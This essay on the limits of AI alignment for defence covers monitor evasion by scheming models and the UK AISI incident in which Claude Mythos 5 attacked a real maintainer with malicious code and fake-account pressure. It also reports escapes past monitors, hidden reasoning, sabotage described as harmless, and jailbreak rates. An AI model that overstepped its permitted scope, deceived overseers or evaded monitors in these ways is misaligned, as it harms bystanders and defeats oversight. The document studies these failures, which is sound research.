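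The sum assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for an AI. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a hidden flaw that makes all its actions harmful, and the rest are harmless. The expected number of harmful actions in a million is still 100, but there is a 99.99% chance of none and a 0.01% chance of a million. Copies of one model share its flaws, so real systems probably fall between the two cases. A company that has seen no harm for a year may have a very reliable AI, or it may not yet have met the situation that triggers the flaw.

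The calculation also assumes that the check is equally likely to miss any harmful action. Suppose there are 100 kinds of harmful action, and the check always catches 95 of them and always misses the other five. If the AI does harm by accident, its mistakes will be spread across all 100 kinds, and the check will catch 95% of them. If the AI wants to do harm and knows which kinds the check misses, it will choose only from those, and all its harmful actions will get through. It could also behave well for months and wait until a single harmful action would be enough to achieve its aim. The company could not then use the one in 10,000 or the 95% to estimate its risk, because it measured both while the AI was behaving well.

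An AI that makes honest mistakes can do defensive work if its error rate is modest, its work is checked reasonably well, and no single mistake would do unacceptable harm. If the AI may be scheming, people need either a check that works on every kind of harmful action or restrictions that make the worst actions impossible.

### What happened in the UK test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The institute was testing how well AI agents could attack computer networks. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network, and had access to the open internet, as a real attacker would. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment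 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. The task was extremely easy to check, since anyone can quickly confirm whether an agent has found the right flag. But that check doesn't cover how the agent tried to find the flag, which is where it misbehaved. So even easily checked work is safe to delegate only if the AI can't do much damage while doing it.

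In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated why the model acted as it did. During the incident, Mythos 5 had stated that the maintainer was a simulated character. The researchers added facts to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

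After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Asking these models about right and wrong would therefore have been a misleading way to decide whether to trust them.

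Järviniemi and colleagues found no sign of a secret plan. They think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of "motivated reasoning", probably because it was so focused on completing its task. It often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't real, and all the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported that conclusion. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too.

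This kind of failure lies between honest error and scheming, and it complicates the calculation above. A model that convinces itself that its target is legitimate may leave an explanation that also convinces whoever is checking. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company for this reason. A check can therefore miss the most harmful actions even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

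The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Anthropic models may be better aligned than Mythos 5 or just better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of samples, while the newer models did so much more often. Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of samples that the results it was getting were fabricated.

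These attack rates come from cybersecurity challenges run with safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary work. AISI pointed out that its test conditions don't match the commercial use of Mythos 5. The case is still relevant to defence because, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers the model only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. Anthropic supplies it without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. The company evidently thinks that a model with known alignment faults can do useful defensive work if it chooses who gets access.

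AISI responded mainly by improving its security. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that it could resume most of its testing by 1 October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) states the principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. This approach lets people get useful work from a model they don't trust by taking away its dangerous options, without solving alignment first.

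### Checks that get weaker

That approach works only while the restrictions and checks keep up with the models, and there is evidence that the checks are falling behind. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, but this helps less if the model can do more of its thinking without writing. AISI estimated how long a strong mathematics student would need for the hardest problems that a model could solve without written working. The estimate was about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most about six minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings. In another experiment, AISI told models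 to escape from a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The second result is less bad than it sounds, because the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But the trend matters for anyone planning to rely on a check. If the check in the earlier example missed 45% of harmful actions instead of 5%, 45 would get through each month instead of five, even if the AI behaved no worse.

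A model's public account of its work can also differ from its private reasoning. UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued, it reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for two older models. AISI doesn't know why. Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued the sabotage, so greater capability doesn't always make the problem worse. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which frontier models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code and mislabelled data. Writing code and labelling data are both routine parts of defensive work.

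In April 2026 Anthropic said that the standard of rigour it had applied to Mythos Preview would be insufficient for more capable models. It judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had found errors in its training, monitoring and security, but didn't think they posed a significant danger at that level of capability.

More than two dozen sources told Axios that by November many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Staff were debating options that included keeping such models inside the company, selling narrower products to a limited group, and no longer training more powerful models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*). Some sources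 described models that had been impossible to contain or control even in internal tests.

This is testimony from unnamed people, and a model that is hard to contain in a test may still be far from being able to disempower humanity. But it somewhat supports Carlsmith's worry that the sweet spot will be short. The models that could help most with defence may be the ones that companies are afraid to use for it. Keeping them internal wouldn't avoid the problem, because a company that uses a model for its own research is still delegating work to it.

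### When somebody else gives the orders

An AI can also do harm if an outsider takes control of it. Suppose a cryptocurrency exchange has an AI tool that watches its accounts for theft and can move funds to safety when it finds something suspicious. A thief tricks an employee into giving away a password, logs in as the tool's administrator and orders it to move customers' money to an account the thief controls. The tool obeys, and the exchange loses the money.

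An attacker could take over a defensive AI even if it were perfectly aligned. An aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants, but that doesn't help much if an attacker can send it instructions that seem to come from the principal. The more access the AI has, the more an attacker gains by taking it over. Better alignment might make the AI quicker to notice that an order is out of character. Limiting its permissions and requiring a person to confirm large transfers would help even if it didn't notice.

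### Which jobs need strong alignment

An AI needs very little alignment to write machine-checked proofs on a computer with no outside connections, or to design air filters that engineers will test before installing them. It can also flag suspicious transcripts for people to read, so long as nobody assumes the unflagged ones are safe. Repairing software requires more trust, because tests can show that a repair removes the known flaw but seldom that it adds no new one. A formal proof can show this only if somebody has written down what the program must never do.

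Guarding a live network requires still better alignment, because nobody can review each action in time. The owner can make up for an imperfect AI by limiting what it is allowed to do. If the worst it can do is disconnect a computer for ten minutes, five mistakes a month may be acceptable in exchange for stopping attacks, and deliberate sabotage would do little more harm than accidents.

Strong alignment is necessary where an AI has wide access and people can't tell whether it has done the job properly until it is too late to undo the damage. Such jobs include commanding weapons, running the response to a large cyberattack with the power to shut down whole systems, and deciding whether a more capable successor is safe to use. In these jobs, one failure may be enough to cause irreversible damage, and a scheming AI could choose when to fail. If the other risks do move too fast for people to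 respond, these are the jobs people will be under most pressure to hand to AI.

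## Which problems cannot be left for aligned AI to solve later?

Suppose developers produce AI that people can trust with even the hardest jobs. Leaving the other problems to that AI is a good plan only if they are still solvable when it arrives and the people who control it want to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can be left for later and others can't, mostly for reasons of timing.

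### Where waiting makes sense

Their clearest case for waiting is drug discovery. If AI will soon make the search for new drugs much faster, hiring more people to search by hand achieves little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemist joins the search today and that in three years AI can do the work of 100,000 chemists. The AI would then do the chemist's three years of work in about 16 minutes. The chemist's discoveries may help patients in the meantime, but they make almost no difference to anyone who falls ill afterwards.

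This argument applies mainly to the search for promising molecules. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slow experiments to limit the speed-up in fields such as drug development, because researchers still have to give the drug to patients and wait for the results. A health ministry that expects many new candidate drugs therefore has a reason to expand its trial capacity early.

They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes human preferences, since both will probably come late in the period of rapid progress. They would still like a few people to become experts in these technologies, because they could affect other problems.

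### Problems that arrive first

A problem cannot be left for aligned AI to solve later if it arrives before AI can manage it. For example, people already misuse AI, and a small group might seize a state with AI of only intermediate ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI may be able to disrupt how a society reasons together before anyone can use AI to govern such disruptive systems competently. One company could release a very persuasive chatbot in an afternoon, but deciding what such chatbots may do, and making companies comply, requires a regulator that people trust.

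People can sometimes delay a problem until superintelligence can help solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System, at least for a while or without widespread approval. Humanity could then use superintelligence to work out how to govern space before anyone starts claiming it. Deferring the problem this way still takes early work, because somebody has to negotiate the agreement before the launches begin.

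### Precedents and slow institutions

The best chance to influence some problems comes before they arrive. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that countries were already setting norms and laws on autonomous weapons, which could affect how far those countries later build up drone armies. They also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one had stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. If governments soon decide who may mine asteroids, they could set a precedent for much larger claims.

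One long-lived space treaty is weak evidence that new norms would survive an intelligence explosion. For most of the treaty's 60 years, hardly anyone could have made money by breaking its rules on owning things in space. A rule on asteroid mining would be much harder to maintain once automated industry made asteroids valuable. But this is also a reason to agree on rules early, because governments give up less by accepting a rule before they can profit from breaking it.

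Treaties and new institutions can also take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily make this much faster. Suppose a treaty needs six years of ordinary negotiation, AI that doubles the pace arrives in two years, and the danger arrives in four and a half. Governments that start today finish in four years, after two years at the ordinary pace and two at double pace. Governments that wait for the AI finish in five years, six months too late. If AI made negotiation six times faster, they could safely wait, because they would finish in three years. So the case for starting now depends on how much of the delay comes from people consulting, bargaining and voting, which AI can't simply do for them.

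Replacing people in power is also slow. Political terms usually last years, chief executives stay about as long, and finding a successor can take months or more. The people in charge when superintelligence arrives may therefore be those whom voters and company boards chose well before, and they may have no time to learn what they don't already know. MacAskill and Moorhouse want voters, investors and journalists to help more responsible people into these positions now.

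AI researchers have influence because companies need them, but that influence will run out sooner. They could form what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. Once AI can do their jobs, such a refusal will have very little effect on the employer.

### A bargain that works only before the race is over

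MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an agreement that the United States and China could reach only while nobody knows which of them will get superintelligence first. Each would promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. Both countries could gain, they argue, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of 100%.

The two options give the same amount on average, so the argument depends on risk aversion. A party is risk-averse about resources if it values each extra unit less than the one before. A simple model of this is the utility function *u*(*x*) = √*x*, where *x* is the party's share of all resources, so having nothing is worth 0 and having everything is worth 1.

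Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning the race and the United States has an 80% chance. They can race or agree in advance on a 20/80 split.

| | Value to China | Value to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Race, winner takes all | 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 | 0.8 × √1 = 0.80 |
| Agree on a 20/80 split | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

Both do better with the agreement. China would accept any share above 4%, because √0.04 = 0.2, and the United States would accept any share above 64%, because √0.64 = 0.8. So any deal that gives China between 4% and 36% suits both.

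If the United States wins, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and honouring the deal is worth 0.89. It then no longer has a selfish reason to share, and China has nothing to offer in return.

The room for a deal shrinks well before the race ends. If the leader has a chance *p* of winning, it will insist on a share of at least *p*², and the other side will insist on at least (1 − *p*)². What remains for them to bargain over is

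1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This comes to half of everything when the two sides have equal chances, 32% when the leader has an 80% chance, and about 2% when the leader has a 99% chance. If the two sides waited until they were certain who was ahead, they would lose most of their reason to agree.

The result depends heavily on how each side's utility grows with its resources. If utility grows in proportion to resources, neither side gains from the split. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to be risk-averse because superintelligence will create so much wealth that 80% of it would be nearly as good as all of it. That seems reasonable for consumption but less so for security, because a government might put little value on a 20% share if a rival with the other 80% could take it.

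The risk of rogue AI makes an agreement more attractive. Suppose racing carries a 10% chance that a misaligned AI takes everything from both countries, and an agreement removes that risk. The range of possible shares for China then widens from 4–36% to about 3–48%, because both sides have more to lose by racing. If researchers reduced this risk without an agreement, this reason to bargain would weaken.

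But alignment could also help with the hardest part of the bargain, getting the winner to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making these commitments credible is very challenging, and think AI might help. If outsiders could verify that a country's AIs follow a published specification, other countries would have a good idea of how those AIs would behave in almost any situation. The two governments still could not wait for this, because they would have to agree on terms before the race was decided, perhaps before anyone could verify that the AIs would respect them.

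The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. People who later learn they could be in that group will have a reason to resist the restriction.

### Advice that nobody uses

A superintelligence that could solve a problem is no help if the relevant officials can't use it. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models in early 2025. Governments can secure confidentiality agreements with developers before a crisis. Researchers can also collect data and prepare well-defined questions to make AI useful for a given problem sooner. If AI is advancing quickly, a gain of a few months could be very valuable and might mean that the help comes before the problem does.

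Access to AI advisers may not be enough. Officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. They may well choose AI the same way and pick models that flatter them. Alignment in Christiano's narrow sense doesn't rule this out, because flattery may be what the officials want. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want developers to decide early how AI advisers should behave, including whether they should challenge their users' views and refuse to help a politician pursue narrow self-interest.

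Decision-makers may also fail to notice when it is time to act if each advance looks modest by itself. They could agree in advance on a trigger, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine learning researchers, and have a plan ready for when it is reached.

### Is it too late to start?

A problem that can't wait may still be too hard to solve in time. In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (November 2025, revised March 2026), Dickens argues that if AI transforms the world within ten years, research begun now will not solve the problems that remain after alignment. Dickens writes that researchers don't know how much progress they are making or how much is left to do, and adds that some comparable questions in philosophy have seen very little progress in 300 years.

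Several of these problems could each ruin the future, and most lines of research address only one. If there were five such problems, and research had an independent 50% chance of solving each in time, the chance of solving all five would be about 3%.

Dickens thinks a little more research on which strategy to choose is worthwhile, but people eventually have to choose. That leaves three serious options.

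The first is to pause the development of frontier AI until people know how to solve these problems. Dickens thinks the case for a pause is in one way stronger for these problems than for alignment, because companies are at least trying to solve alignment and almost entirely ignore the others. He makes a partial exception for Anthropic, which does some work on AI welfare. The case is also weaker in one way, because most people don't care much about the welfare of AIs or wild animals and might not use the extra time to work on it. An aligned superintelligence might even do better than they would.

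Another option is to build AI of roughly human ability, stop there, and use it to work on the remaining problems before anyone builds superintelligence. This plan doesn't help with misalignment or misuse, because the AI would already have to be aligned well enough and impossible to trick into unethical work. It also requires a pause, though a later one. Without a pause, people would have to solve everything after AI greatly raises productivity but before AI controls the future. Dickens expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so it would probably produce a superintelligence before it had settled the philosophical questions.

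People could instead try to steer superintelligence towards solving these problems itself. Training it to do this would be difficult because nobody can reliably judge the best philosophical work. Dickens writes that experts can tell Kant is a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but he doubts they can say whether Kant is better than Hume. He knew of nobody working on this approach full-time, and for it to work, AI companies would have to adopt the researchers' methods.

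Dickens favours a pause, though he doubts people can achieve one. The commenter who expected a superintelligence with adequate values to solve the other problems itself objected that these options assume an unlikely future. In the commenter's view, the world will probably go straight from human-level AI to superintelligence.

Dickens answers this in his essay. An AI that has worked out the right ethics would also have to act on it, even where people want something else. He points out that nearly all moral philosophers agree factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. An obedient superintelligence could understand their arguments perfectly and still help a company run its farms more cheaply. The commenter's hope depends on a benevolent AI, and participants in the discussion below the essay could name only one developer who might be aiming for that. This was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of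 OpenAI who now runs his own company and has said he wants AI that cares about all sentient beings. One participant noted that his company had not yet published any alignment research, so nobody could tell whether it was working on this.

Another commenter thought that most of the problems on Dickens's list were more tractable than he allowed. Getting AIs to take animal welfare seriously, for example, is largely a matter of governance. This objection also seems right for many of the problems MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind. Letting civil servants use better AI doesn't require a philosophical discovery. A temporary ban on interstellar probes doesn't require a theory of who should own the galaxy, and a good ban would leave that question open. Dickens's argument is strongest for problems where people don't yet know what a solution would look like, such as what humans owe to digital minds.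 But later AI might also help most with those problems, if it turns out to be good at philosophy.

### Eighteen months

The time available may be much shorter than ten years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revises the group's earlier predictions. It forecasts that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably see the arrival of an AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

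Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecasting model.

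The group's August forecasts were far off, and its new ones could be too. METR itself would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and some of the group's simpler methods have the AI researcher arriving in mid-2028. Other forecasters expect slower progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's estimate, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that many sceptics remain.

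On 19 November, three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider it the strongest of three serious proposals before Congress (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). However, most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

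If the bill had become law on 4 December 2026, the day its sponsors published their outline, most of it would have taken effect in June 2028. For those measures to be in place by the start of 2028, Congress would have had to pass the bill by July 2026, more than four months before the outline appeared. If Patel is right that superintelligence will arrive in 2030, the measures could still have a year and a half to work before then, but only if Congress passes them almost at once.

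Congress's recent record makes that unlikely. The FRONTIER Act, one of the rival proposals, went from discussion draft to formal introduction in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. But introduction is an early step. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills that cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September.

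Voluntary agreements have moved faster. In late September, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson previewed a pact under which AI companies would police themselves. Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that it raised questions about enforcement. By early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, about three months after the preview. They had also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline may face no consequence beyond embarrassment.

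The short forecasts strengthen MacAskill and Moorhouse's case against waiting, but they also mean that Dickens's objection applies to more than research. If the AI Futures Project is right, a treaty that needs five years would come too late, as would a philosophical programme that needs ten. The best candidates for early work would then be measures that take only months, such as new rules for government purchases of AI, or the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt, which is the only major part of the SAFE AI Act that would apply almost immediately.

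A pause is the extreme case of a problem that cannot be left for superintelligence to solve. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that replaces their researchers. Christiano now wants a pause too, until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz reports that he sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, less time than most of the SAFE AI Act would need to take effect.

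## Does aligning models stop people from misusing AI?

People already use AI to do harm, so we can't leave misuse for a future aligned superintelligence to solve. Alignment work might reduce misuse today by producing models that refuse to help with attacks and models that defenders can trust. How much it helps depends on whom the models are aligned with and whether attackers need those models.

### Teaching a model to refuse

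Developers teach a chatbot to refuse requests in much the same way they teach it to be helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that alignment researchers helped develop, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. The model becomes more helpful if raters favor answers that satisfy the user, and it learns to refuse if they also rate it highly for turning down a request such as one for bomb-making instructions.

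*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had gone through a round of RLHF for helpfulness but not yet the round for harmlessness. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. This version, which OpenAI did not release, was dangerous because it was trying to do what its user wanted, which made it aligned with that user by Christiano's definition.

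Guest and colleagues define alignment by what the developer intends, so an aligned model refuses requests when the developer wants it to. Better alignment in this sense reduces misuse by the public. But it makes things worse when the developer, or a government in control of the developer, wants to misuse the model. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem".

Users who are refused often try again with a different story. Training a model to resist such attempts, known as jailbreaks, is much like the rest of alignment, since the model has to behave as intended in situations its training didn't cover. With jailbreaks, though, someone is actively looking for those situations. Progress has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models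 did. It was also readier than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

Fable 5.1, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.1, has the same weights but extra safeguards, so Anthropic doesn't rely on the model's own refusals to prevent misuse. These safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that detect and block risky requests in fields such as biology. Because classifiers work outside the model, they can stop a good deal of misuse without making the model better aligned, although they also block some harmless requests.

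The effort a developer puts into safeguards makes a large difference. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers were comparing a competitor's model with those of their employer, Anthropic, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

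### Models that anyone can modify

Safeguards on one company's model don't restrict people who use another, and attackers can remove the safeguards built into an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who has published the weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Refusal training remains, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers seldom needed to do so. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a cybersecurity task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

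Safeguards on a leading model can therefore delay attackers but not stop them, because attackers can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this wait by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

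The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch's capability index built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in October 2026 with a score of 160. The closed models with the nearest scores were GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

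Cyber abilities don't always spread more slowly than others. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.3's predecessor, which came out in June 2026, matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in cyber ability. AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months for recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

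### How long a defender's lead lasts

These figures can overstate how much time defenders have, because the lag keeps growing until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out and attackers could first download it. GLM-5.3 was roughly four months behind GPT-5.5 when it came out in August, not six or seven. But Raschka points out that companies may reach a given level before they release anything. They could give chosen defenders access during that time.

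Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made comparable abilities available to everyone, without meaningful safeguards. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The defenders therefore had a head start of four to five months.

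That is enough time to find many flaws, but not always to get rid of them. Suppose a software company finds a flaw in April and releases a patch in May, but a hospital doesn't install it until November. If an open-weight model that can exploit the flaw comes out at the end of August, the hospital is exposed for two months or more. A better system for installing updates would shorten that period, but more alignment research would not.

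A published security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing per attack. In such cases, defenders stay ahead of attackers only for as long as it takes to deliver the fix.

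Each new generation of closed models gives defenders a new lead. If they use each lead to fix the flaws that the next open-weight models could find, they may be able to stay ahead for a long time. This strategy suits software much better than biology, because a repaired software flaw is gone for good, while nobody can fix the human immune system's weaknesses in four months.

People disagree about whether to try to lengthen the lead. Guest and colleagues want governments to limit the open release of the most powerful models and keep malicious actors away from large computing clusters. A Lawfare columnist calls keeping dangerous models out of bad actors' hands an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on making computer systems more secure. Based on the measurements, the columnist seems right about the long run, but a hospital with old software would still be much better off with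 ten months of warning than with four.

### What happened when novices tried laboratory work

A cyberattacker needs only a computer, while someone making a biological weapon also has to succeed in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the safety classifiers were off.

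The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together simulated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to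 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would still have been only 73%.

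There are stronger reasons not to apply the result to late 2026. When the trial began, participants were using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. Many didn't make full use of them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. People have since had more than a year to get better at using AI, and newer tools make fewer mistakes on the kind of analysis that the models got wrong in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The result also doesn't cover experienced teams, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

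The trial gives a reason to distrust tests done only on computers, because the models had outscored experts on written biology tests but gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

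Anthropic has placed Mythos 5 and both of its successors between the two. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it called the decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It made the same decision about Mythos 5.1 in September, with some uncertainty, and about Mythos 5.2 in November.

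These decisions depend heavily on exercises in which people work with the model, according to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1. In results for the newest model quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still bad at judging which ideas were new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

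The open-weight lag makes the lower threshold more worrying. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's general index, and Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic places at CB-1. If Kimi's knowledge of biology has kept pace with its general ability, anyone has been able to download a model with CB-1 capabilities since 4 November. A general index can't establish whether it has, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. But by the time a government has proof, the model may already be on thousands of private computers.

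### Defences that work whichever model the attacker uses

Some defences work equally well whether an attacker used a closed model, a modified open-weight one or a textbook. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. An attacker may look for a supplier that doesn't check, so screening works best if the law requires it of every supplier. Screening depends very little on AI, and it makes the materials harder to obtain, a step that Hong and colleagues left out of their trial.

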